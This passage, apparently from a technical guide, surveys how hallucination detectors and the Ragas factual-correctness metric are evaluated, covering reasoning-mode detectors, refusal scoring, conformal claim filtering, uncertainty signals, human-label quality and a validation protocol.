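Asking a detector to reason before it judges an answer can make it more accurate overall but worse at catching hallucinations when the developer can tolerate very few false alarms. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors with and without reasoning on six sets of context-based answers. Lynx-8B, a model trained to detect hallucinations, was 83.0% accurate with reasoning and 71.9% accurate without it. But when the researchers set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 1% of sound answers, it caught 35.4% of hallucinations with reasoning and 46.5% without.

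The next table applies Lynx-8B's published rates to 1,000 answers of which 50 are hallucinated.

| Setting | Hallucinations caught | Sound answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold, with reasoning | 41 | 164 | 20% |
| At most 5% false alarms, with reasoning | 30 | 48 | 39% |
| At most 5% false alarms, without reasoning | 30 | 48 | 38% |
| At most 1% false alarms, with reasoning | 18 | 10 | 65% |
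| At most 1% false alarms, without reasoning | 23 | 10 | 71% |

Reasoning pushes the model's probabilities toward 0 or 1, even when the model is wrong. In a related test on harmful text, a model at first gave a harmless input a 9% probability of being unsafe, but raised it to 99% as it reasoned. A higher threshold can't filter out mistakes that the model makes with near certainty.

The effect isn't universal. On questions about COVID-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B detected 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without it, at the same 1% limit. Averaging the probabilities from the two modes raised the detection rate to 79.2%, and across the six sets the average generally matched or beat the better mode. Averaging seems the safest option if the developer can run the detector twice.

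These findings matter for the Ragas metric because its checker writes a reason before each verdict, and the verdict is only 1 or 0. A developer can adjust the threshold for the whole answer, but can make the checker require more certainty for each claim only by rewriting the prompt. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number may not help much. In the tests on harmful text, QwQ-32B without reasoning caught 30.6% of unsafe examples at the 1% limit when the researchers used the probabilities of its output words, and 10.0% when they used its stated confidence.

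### Scoring refusals separately

A refusal has few or no factual claims to check, and claim-level metrics can score it oddly. Roychowdhury and colleagues published the judge's output for two refusals in their telecom study. In one, the model wrote "NO ANSWER FOUND" and explained that the passage was about a different operation. The judge listed both statements as false positives. With no true positives, the factual part of the score was 0, and the answer correctness score of 0.111 came entirely from the similarity part. Faithfulness was also 0.

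In the second refusal, the model again wrote that it had found no answer, and explained that the text didn't give the bandwidth in question. This time the judge rated the statements as supported by the passage, so faithfulness was 1. The judge also counted the model's mention of a related bandwidth limit as a true positive, and answer correctness was 0.588. A rule that flagged answers with faithfulness below 0.5 would have flagged the first refusal as a hallucination and passed the second.

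*Eywa* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, found the opposite problem, in which one scorer could give credit for a refusal even when the question had an answer. The paper therefore sets F1 to 0 whenever the model refuses an answerable question.

The way refusals are scored can change a system's average considerably. *MARO* (2026) tests systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, with 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions in each run. One system refused all 10 unanswerable questions but also 18 or 19 of the answerable ones. If it refused 18 and averaged 0.80 on the 72 it answered, its average for the answerable questions would be 0.80 with refusals excluded and 0.64 with refusals scored as zero.

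| Treatment of refusals | Average over 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Every refusal scores 0 | 0.58 |
| Refusals score 1 only if the question is unanswerable | 0.68 |
| Every refusal scores 1 | 0.86 |

It is clearer to identify refusals before splitting the answers into claims, and then report three numbers:

- **Correct refusals:** the share of unanswerable questions that the system refuses, here 100%.
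- **False refusals:** the share of answerable questions that it refuses, here 20%.
- **Score on attempted questions:** the average factual correctness of its answers to answerable questions, here 0.80.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses the same three measures, with accuracy in place of factual correctness. *DeclineCraft* (2026) likewise separates answerable from unanswerable questions, so its rates don't depend on how many of each the test contains. *RefusalBench* (2025) counts answers to unanswerable questions as missed refusals. These answers usually have no reference answer to compare with, but an evaluator can still check their faithfulness.

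The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a refusal. Another system in *MARO* never refused outright, but on unanswerable questions it mostly admitted that the information was missing and then offered something related. The system looks careful if that counts as a refusal and overconfident if it counts as an answer. *DeclineCraft* found that the model Command A refused 69.7% of unanswerable questions and Qwen3.5 only 35.1%, but Qwen3.5 had rejected the premise of most of the others, which a more lenient rule would count as refusing. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) goes further and counts a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty as an error, not a hallucination. Under the definition for context-based answers, an unsupported claim would still be a hallucination even if the model hedged elsewhere in the answer.

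A third category for hedged answers would avoid forcing them into either group. People should check a sample of the labels, because an LLM judge may not apply them reliably. In *MARO*, the judge's refusal labels matched human labels in only 45 of 80 unanswerable cases, while fixed rules matched in 67.

False refusals can also have different causes. In about half of those in *MARO*, the search had found supporting evidence, which suggests the instruction to refuse was too strict. The rest followed failed searches, so the model was right to refuse, but the system as a whole had failed.

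### Removing doubtful claims

A system can delete the claims with the lowest confidence scores and show the rest, instead of flagging the whole answer. Conformal filtering does this with a threshold meant to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) credits the method to a 2024 paper by Mohri and Hashimoto. Chen and colleagues describe its steps.

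1. Collect a set of answers, called the calibration set, and split them into claims.
2. Label each claim as supported or unsupported, and have a checker give it a score, with higher scores for better support.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is supported.
4. Sort these thresholds and choose one high enough for the target.
5. Delete every claim in a new answer that doesn't score above the chosen threshold.

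Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and only the third is unsupported. The threshold for this answer is 0.60, which removes the third claim but also the fourth, even though it is supported.

For n answers and an acceptable error rate of α, the system orders the answers' thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 answers and an error rate of 10%, that is the 90th-lowest. The threshold required for a new answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 99, so the chosen threshold has at least a 90% chance of being high enough.

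This reasoning requires new answers to be exchangeable with those in the calibration set, which roughly means coming from the same mix of questions, models and documents. The labels also have to be right. The filter limits factual errors if the labels record whether claims are true, and hallucinations if the labels record whether the context supports the claims.

A 90% target means that every remaining claim is supported in at least 90% of answers, not that 90% of the claims in each answer are supported. The guarantee applies only on average, so a system could do better than the target on easy questions and worse on hard ones. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) offers a version that holds within each group of questions.

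Even when the guarantee holds, the filter may remove most of the answer. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the method on systems that search several times before answering, using two models and three sets of 60 questions. Before filtering, 56–76% of answers were fully supported. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to 96–97%, but kept only 4–31% of the claims and left 49–90% of the answers empty.

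An empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claims. For GPT-4o mini on one set of search-engine questions, the method met its target mostly by removing every claim from answers. Only 9.7% of answers had any claims left, and just 72% of those were fully supported.

The small calibration set may explain part of the loss. Each cutoff was chosen from the thresholds of 30 calibration answers. For a 95% target, the formula gives position 31 × 0.95, which rounds up to 30, so the highest threshold was applied to every answer. One bad calibration answer could therefore decide how much the filter deleted. A larger set would make the cutoff less extreme, but it wouldn't make the scores better at separating supported claims from unsupported ones.

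Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the calibration set doesn't match the new answers. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and filtered answers from a smaller open model, the share of answers without errors could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Replacing some true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones made that share drop sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but filtering then left far more answers empty. In practice, a developer wouldn't know how many false claims to add.

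A small entailment model scored claims at least as well as large language models did, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

Deleting claims can also mislead users when the claims depend on each other. Suppose an answer says that customers can get a refund within 30 days, and then that only unopened items qualify. If a filter deletes the second claim, the remaining answer is supported but misleading. Filtering therefore suits lists of separate facts better than instructions or policies with conditions.

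### Detection without a reference

Uncertainty-based detection uses signs that the model was unsure of its answer, so it doesn't need a reference. One approach is to ask the model the same question several times. Bouchard and colleagues split the original answer into claims and use an NLI model to estimate how strongly each of the other answers entails each claim. The claim's confidence is the average:

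Confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m

Here m is the number of extra answers, and each p is the probability that a given extra answer entails the claim. If five extra answers give 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the confidence is their average, 0.56. In the reported tests, averaging did as well as or better than more complicated methods, such as turning each claim into a new question. Scoring claims also generally worked better than scoring sentences.

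The method suits closed-book questions, where there are no passages to check claims against. Its main weakness is that a model can make the same mistake in every answer, which gives a false claim high confidence. It also requires generating several answers for every question.

The other approach uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the words in its answer. Ansari and Agrahari use perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to those words, given the question and the retrieved passages. They report the chance that a hallucinated answer has higher perplexity than a sound one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

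| Test | Chance that the hallucinated answer has higher perplexity |
|---|---|
| Small unsupported changes to answers, eight combinations of model and dataset | 81% to 91% |
| Gemma-3-4B on HotpotQA, one passage | 29% |
| Gemma-3-4B on HotpotQA, two passages | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD, one passage | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD, two passages | 76% |
| Human-labelled answers from RAGTruth | 58% |

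When the context was a single passage, which often lacked the key fact, the signal was reversed in the two cases shown. The 20% figure is uncertain because only 7 of the 100 answers in that test were sound, but the Gemma result is in the same direction. The low result on RAGTruth suggests that perplexity is much worse at detecting naturally occurring mistakes than planted ones.

Ansari and Agrahari also found thresholds at which at least 95% of flags were right in the tests with small changes. These thresholds typically caught 37% of the hallucinated answers. If those tests were evenly divided between hallucinated and sound answers, only about half of the flags would be right at the same threshold in a system where 5% of answers are hallucinated.

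*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports a stronger result with entropy, which measures how widely the model's probability is spread over possible next words. Across 2,000 context-based answers, entropy and hallucination correlated at 0.85. When entropy was low, 94% of answers were grounded in fact, and when it was high, 72% were hallucinated. The researchers read 100 high-entropy failures and found that in 67 of them, the search had returned a passage on the right topic with contradictory facts. The model's uncertainty may therefore have reflected a conflict between the passage and what the model had learned in training.

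Uncertainty can help a developer choose which answers to check first if the passages contain enough information to answer the question.

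## Testing the score against known errors and human judgement

Researchers test factual correctness scores mainly by planting errors in good answers and checking whether the score falls, or by having people judge ordinary answers and checking whether the score matches their judgments. Researchers know exactly which errors they planted, but these may be unlike the errors that models make. Human judgments cover natural errors, but people overlook some of them and disagree about others.

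### The EURECOM test with planted errors

In 2025, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues at EURECOM, a graduate school in France, tested the Ragas metric with planted errors in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* (the English version is *Can We Trust the Judges?*, mentioned earlier). They took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, and produced five versions of each answer. The original answers were 250 to 700 characters long.

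A program made the versions in five steps.

1. A language model paraphrases the reference answer without changing its meaning. This is level 0.
2. A grammar parser marks phrases that carry facts, such as dates and quantities. It skips the subjects of sentences and any phrase that shares a word with the question.
3. A language model ranks the phrases by importance, and the program keeps the top 80% or so.
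4. The program divides these phrases into four groups, each with a mix of important and minor ones.
5. A language model changes one group at a time into something plausible but wrong. Each level keeps the errors of the level before it, so level 4 has the most.

One answer is about Independence Day in the United States. Level 1 moves the Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August 1776, and level 2 changes the year to 1781. Level 3 turns the federal holiday into an unofficial event. At level 4, the colonies break away from Spanish instead of British rule.

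The researchers scored all 500 versions with the Ragas metric, with a variant in which an open model splits the answers into claims and a DeBERTa classifier checks them, and with six LLM judges that graded each answer as a whole.

| Method | Language model | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Splitting plus classifier | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
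| Splitting plus classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| LLM judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| LLM judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| LLM judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| LLM judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| LLM judge | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| LLM judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |

The numbers are negative because the level of corruption goes up from 0 to 4 while a good score goes down. A value of −1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean that the score had nothing to do with the errors. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the score follows a straight line as the level rises. Kendall's tau considers only the order:

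τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five versions of an answer make ten pairs. If the score falls at every level, all ten pairs are in the opposite order and τ is −1. If two neighboring versions swap places, τ is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8. If the published figure of −0.95 is an average over questions, it is equivalent to one such swap in about every four questions.

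The average Ragas score fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2, which is close to the share of facts that the program leaves unchanged. Prometheus scores were much flatter because they were too low for some correct answers and too high for some wrong ones.

The fairest comparison in the table is between the two uses of Llama 3.3 70B. It did better splitting answers into claims for a claim-level method than acting as a judge, so the advantage of claim-level scoring here didn't come only from using a better language model.

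The classifier variant is available as *TruthScore*, a Python package that can run entirely on local computers and lets users choose the classifier. Its developers describe it as a faithful reimplementation of the Ragas metric, but the steps they list only check the response's claims against the reference, which would give precision rather than F1. Before switching from Ragas, a team can check which score the package returns by testing it on an answer that omits a fact from the reference.

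### What the EURECOM test leaves out

The test favors claim-level metrics because the program corrupts answers one fact at a time, so a score based on counting claims should fall roughly in step with the corruption. A judge could reasonably rate the same answers differently. The question in the Independence Day example was who the United States won its independence from, and the first three corrupted versions still mention British rule. A judge that gave those versions high marks for answering the question would do badly on this test.

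Every planted error also replaces one fact with another, so precision and recall fall together. The test has no answers that only add an invented detail or only omit a fact, so it doesn't show how well the metric would detect the unsupported additions that matter most for hallucination.

All six judges were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and newer models would probably do better. Ragas used GPT-4o mini, which Gharsallah and colleagues didn't try as a judge, so part of Ragas's lead over the judges may come from that model. They also acknowledge that some of the planted changes left an answer's meaning intact, while others made the answer contradict itself.

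Human raters had only a small role. Two people compared the program's versions with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better fitted the intended level. Their agreement was low. They chose the same option for 51% of the 80 corrupted pairs, where chance would give 45%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.113.

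This low agreement is less serious than it looks, because in most cases at least one rater thought both versions were good, and the two raters preferred opposite versions only twice. But neither rater scored the answers for correctness, so the study can't show whether the metric's scores match human judgement.

Planted errors can also be far easier to detect than natural ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, a detector fine-tuned on labelled examples reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, a dataset for which researchers asked a model to write hallucinated answers. On natural errors, it reached only 0.671 on RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people marked the hallucinations, and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, the paper's own dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge without fine-tuning, fell less, from 0.825 on HaluEval to 0.694 on TRIVIA+. Planted errors are therefore good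 for finding faults in a metric, but a high score on them is weak evidence that the metric will perform well in use.

### Agreement with people on natural errors

In the original test of Ragas faithfulness, on a dataset called WikiEval, Es and colleagues found that checking statements one by one agreed with human judgement far more often than a grade out of ten did. When Li, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the test in *RAG-Zeval*, the large advantage of splitting answers into statements disappeared, so the original test is now mainly of historical interest. Even ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, made the right choice 90% of the time. With GPT-4o as the model, Ragas scored 94.0%, and ARES, which asks for an overall judgement, scored 95.6%.

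The 280 pairs of answers that people compared for RAGChecker are a harder test. Li and colleagues measured how closely several methods matched these human preferences.

| Method | Does it split answers into claims? | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| ARES with GPT-4o | No | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-L | No | 0.40 |
| Ragas answer similarity | No | 0.41 |
| RAGChecker with GPT-4o | Yes | 0.50 |
| RAG-Zeval, 7 billion parameters | Yes | 0.50 |

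Splitting helped here, and 0.50 is not far below the 0.64 that a second human annotator reached. But the Ragas entry measures embedding similarity, so the test doesn't cover factual correctness.

RAG-Zeval is a small model that lists the claims, quotes the evidence for each and judges it, all in a single output. Li and colleagues trained it on sets of answers that followed a passage more or less closely, and rewarded it when its claim counts ranked the answers correctly. A model trained on the same data to produce only the ranking reached 0.36, which suggests that listing the claims helped.

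Sardana's 2025 comparison of five real-time detectors on six datasets is less informative about splitting answers into claims, because all five gave one score to the whole answer. Several worked well on medical questions, but none did on simplified explanations of complicated subjects. According to the context for one such explanation, nitrogen-fixing bacteria live on the roots of leguminous plants, but the answer said "plants like corn and wheat." This mistake is easy to miss in a fluent paragraph, but a checker could catch it if it were a separate claim.

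Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model was most often the best detector. Sardana didn't test Ragas but cites an earlier study in which Cleanlab's detector beat it. Cleanlab has a link to the comparison, so an independent repeat would be more convincing.

*When Knowledge Changes* (2026) checked four Ragas metrics against whether answers were correct. The metrics did poorly, with F1 scores from 0.08 to 0.57. The best was context recall, which measures the search step, so some of this failure comes from using metrics outside their intended purpose.

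The score may also agree well with people under one judge model but not under another. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Ragas faithfulness agreed well with two experts when GPT-5.1 was the judge. But when GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same 80 answers, Kendall's tau between them was only 0.38, and their scores differed by more than 0.10 on about a third of the answers.

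### Labels that measure something else

A metric can also look bad because the people who labelled the answers used a different standard from the metric's. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied this with 300 closed-book questions and answers from three small models. One standard counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains anything the short reference doesn't support. The other does so only if something in the answer contradicts the reference or is false. The two standards therefore give different labels to a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference.

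Human annotators judged whether each of the 900 answers was true, looking up facts where the reference wasn't enough. They labelled 401 answers as hallucinated and 499 as sound. On the 300 answers that two people labelled, their agreement had a kappa of 0.81.

The researchers then tried several automatic methods. They gave each LLM judge two prompts, one about support in the reference and one about factual correctness. The table shows the published counts summed over the three models' answers.

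| Method | Sound answers wrongly flagged | Hallucinated answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model, reference as premise | 468 (94%) | 6 (1%) |
| GPT-5.4, support prompt | 381 (76%) | 4 (1%) |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 76 (15%) | 47 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support prompt | 84 (17%) | 43 (11%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 54 (11%) | 58 (14%) |
| ROUGE-L | 63 (13%) | 195 (49%) |

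The NLI model flagged nearly everything because it rejects anything the reference doesn't support. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly until the prompt specified that missing information isn't an error. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently accepted true additions even with the stricter prompt. Two strong models can therefore apply the same instruction differently, so the prompt still needs to state the standard even with a better model. In a separate check, removing the extra details from answers cut the share of sound answers wrongly flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%.

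These results matter for factual correctness scores because precision, like the NLI model, measures support rather than truth. Valjakka and colleagues point out that splitting the answer wouldn't help, because it would change the size of the unit but not the standard. The NLI model would also have looked much better if the annotators had judged support, as annotators of context-based answers often do.

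The study covers only short references and answers from older models, but it shows why published accuracy figures for hallucination detectors are hard to compare. Some earlier papers counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3, and others required 0.5.

### Errors that annotators missed

People miss errors even when they apply the right standard. Yu and colleagues relabelled 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, one of the most popular datasets for testing hallucination detectors. A language model disagreed with the original labels on 1,546 of these answers, and two of the researchers reviewed each disagreement. They found hallucinations in 676 answers that the original annotators had marked as having none, about a quarter of the 2,675.

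Many of the newly marked errors are small. In one source, 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer gave "100 passengers and 5 crew." Another answer changed the name Joe Doe to John Doe. Generalizations that went beyond the source were the largest group, at 39% of the new errors, and another 18% were inferences stated as fact. Under the old labels, a detector would have lost points for catching these errors.

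The new labels also need some caution, because the researchers who made them used them to test their own detector, RT4CHART. They reviewed only the answers that the language model had flagged, plus a random sample of 70 others. In that sample, the old labels were right more than 98% of the time. But a separate group had already relabelled 408 of the answers and raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865, so the original labels missed a great deal.

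TRIVIA+ gives some idea of how often individual annotators are wrong. Its contexts average 9,300 characters, and 18 annotators labelled the answers sentence by sentence. After two rounds of training, each was right about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six labels for each sentence. Detectors also did worse on long contexts, with the Claude judge's F1 falling from 0.71 on contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000.

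People can disagree even when they label shorter texts. Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 claims from biographies, and the students agreed on 73% of them. GPT-5-nano agreed with each student about 77% of the time. When human agreement is this low, a metric that matches one person's labels 75% of the time may already match them as often as can be expected.

People may also judge a sentence by its overall impression. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that human annotations of faithfulness don't reliably reflect the individual parts of a sentence. It splits more than 10,000 labelled summary sentences into about five claims each, to compare each human label with both the worst claim and the average. If people tend toward the average, they will pass some sentences that contain one unsupported claim, and a claim-level checker that correctly flags those sentences will seem to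 raise false alarms.

Replacing human labellers with a language model creates a different bias. In TRIVIA+, a prompted judge appeared to have an F1 of 0.93 when tested against labels from an LLM, but its F1 against human labels was 0.69.

### Grey areas

Some disagreements about what counts as a hallucination have no right answer. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts mark hallucinations in 750 summaries by ten models, with two labels for borderline cases. The experts used "benign" for a clear addition that a reader would accept, such as correct background, and "questionable" when the answer depended on whom you ask. They labelled contradictions and unsupported claims that aren't factual "unwanted".

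Agreement depended heavily on these cases. The annotators' Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.75 when only clearly consistent and clearly unwanted cases counted. It fell to 0.68 when benign was added as a third category, and to 0.58 when questionable was added instead. These figures were measured after a round of discussion, before which agreement in some batches was as low as 0.

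Counting borderline cases differently can change how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 48% and tied for third place when only unwanted hallucinations counted. When benign and questionable ones counted too, its rate was 83% and it came seventh, mostly because it often added acceptable background. An evaluator who reports a single hallucination rate has to decide whether to include these cases, even if the report doesn't mention that decision.

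### Whether splitting still helps

FaithBench is also one of several tests that compare splitting an answer into claims with judging it whole. Ragas with GPT-4o had the highest balanced accuracy of all the detectors, at 62.3%. GPT-4o scored 56.2% when it judged whole summaries with a simple prompt, and 52.2% when it reasoned first. However, Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which existing detectors disagreed, including GPT-4o as a judge. This probably made the set harder for GPT-4o than for Ragas, which was not used in the selection. The reasoning model o1-mini reached 61.2% without splitting.

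The detector from Yu and colleagues also did modestly better with splitting. On the 408 relabelled answers, its F1 was 0.776, compared with 0.727 when GPT-4o mini marked the hallucinations directly from a single prompt. The difference was much larger for locating the errors. On a measure of how well the marked text matched the annotators' marks, the full system scored 0.404 and the direct prompt 0.081.

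Small NLI classifiers seem to benefit most from splitting. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting raised the accuracy of fact-checking with an NLI model on all five datasets, by 0.2 percentage points on already simple claims and 25.8 points on complex scientific ones. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* found that splitting plus a classifier beat other small detectors on three of four datasets, but it doesn't claim to beat large commercial models.

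The best evidence on stronger judges comes from *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite each judged how well a reference supported an answer. The atomic and holistic prompts were equally detailed, so splitting answers into claims didn't have the advantage of better instructions, which it may have had in earlier tests.

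The result depended on which text the judge split into claims. On two datasets where the label depended on completeness, splitting the response made every judge less accurate than judging it whole, which makes sense because a list of the response's claims can't show what is missing. On one of these datasets, splitting the reference and checking whether the response covered each claim was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than judging the whole answer, and used 28–29% more tokens. On the other, it roughly matched the whole-answer judgment and used over 60% more tokens. When the task was to spot common misconceptions, splitting the response worked about as well as judging it whole, and significantly better for two of the judges.

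*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a smaller test in which Ragas faithfulness did worse than a direct judge. The documents covered only part of each question, and the author labelled 20 answers by whether they contained an unsupported or added claim. The direct judge agreed with 19 of the labels and Ragas with 15, both using Claude Haiku 4.5. The author had designed the direct judge for these questions, which gave it an advantage. When the author replaced Haiku with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the judge found many more added claims, and the comparison between the two models under test changed.

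Splitting an answer into claims does not generally have the large advantage it showed in early tests. For a single verdict on an answer, a strong judge with a clear prompt can do as well for less money. Splitting is still worth the cost with a small classifier, for finding omissions, and when someone needs to know which part of an answer is wrong. None of the 2026 tests compares the full Ragas factual correctness metric with a current frontier judge on natural errors, so a team that wants to know which is better for its own system will have to test both.

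### A validation protocol

A team can run a useful test with about 200 of its own answers.

1. **Write down the standard.** Decide whether a true claim that the reference doesn't mention counts as an error, and give annotators, judges and the metric the same rule. Include a label for borderline cases.

2. **Choose the answers.** Take 100 at random and another 100 on which the metric and a direct judge disagree. A random sample alone may contain too few errors. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), people gave 100 answers an average of 4.78 out of 5 for faithfulness, and the correlation with the automatic judge was only 0.59, even though the scores were usually close. Use only the random half to estimate how often errors occur.

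3. **Have two people label every answer.** They should work separately, claim by claim, without seeing the scores, and then settle their disagreements. Record how often they agreed beforehand, because it shows how well a metric could be expected to do. Brabant used the correlation of 0.85 between two sets of human scores in this way. At five claims per answer and a minute per claim, the labelling takes each person about 17 hours.

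4. **Check the splitter separately.** Bouchard and colleagues examined 410 claims from 15 answers. They found one that misstated its source and 13 that didn't make sense alone, and noticed three missing claims. An afternoon's work of this kind shows whether low scores come from the splitter or the checker.

5. **Plant different kinds of errors.** Take 20 references with five claims each and write the five versions in the table below. The table gives the scores that the metric should return if it splits and checks everything correctly.

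6. **Compare the metric with a cheaper method.** Give the same language model one prompt that asks for a verdict on the whole answer under the same standard. If the metric is no more accurate, it is worth keeping only if the team uses the list of unsupported claims.

7. **Repeat the scoring with a judge from another company.** If the two judges rank the team's systems differently, have people decide between them on a larger sample.

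| Version of the reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One fact changed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One fact left out | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| One true fact added | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| One false fact added | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

If paraphrases score well below 1, the checker is probably too strict or the splitter is changing the meaning. If a false addition scores lower than a true one, the judge is probably using its own knowledge instead of the reference.

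The team should report false alarms and missed errors separately, each with a margin of uncertainty. For example, if the metric wrongly flags 10 of 100 randomly chosen sound answers, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%. A difference of two or three percentage points between methods on a sample this size is therefore no reason to switch. As with thresholds, if the team changes anything based on these answers, it needs to test the change on a fresh labelled set.
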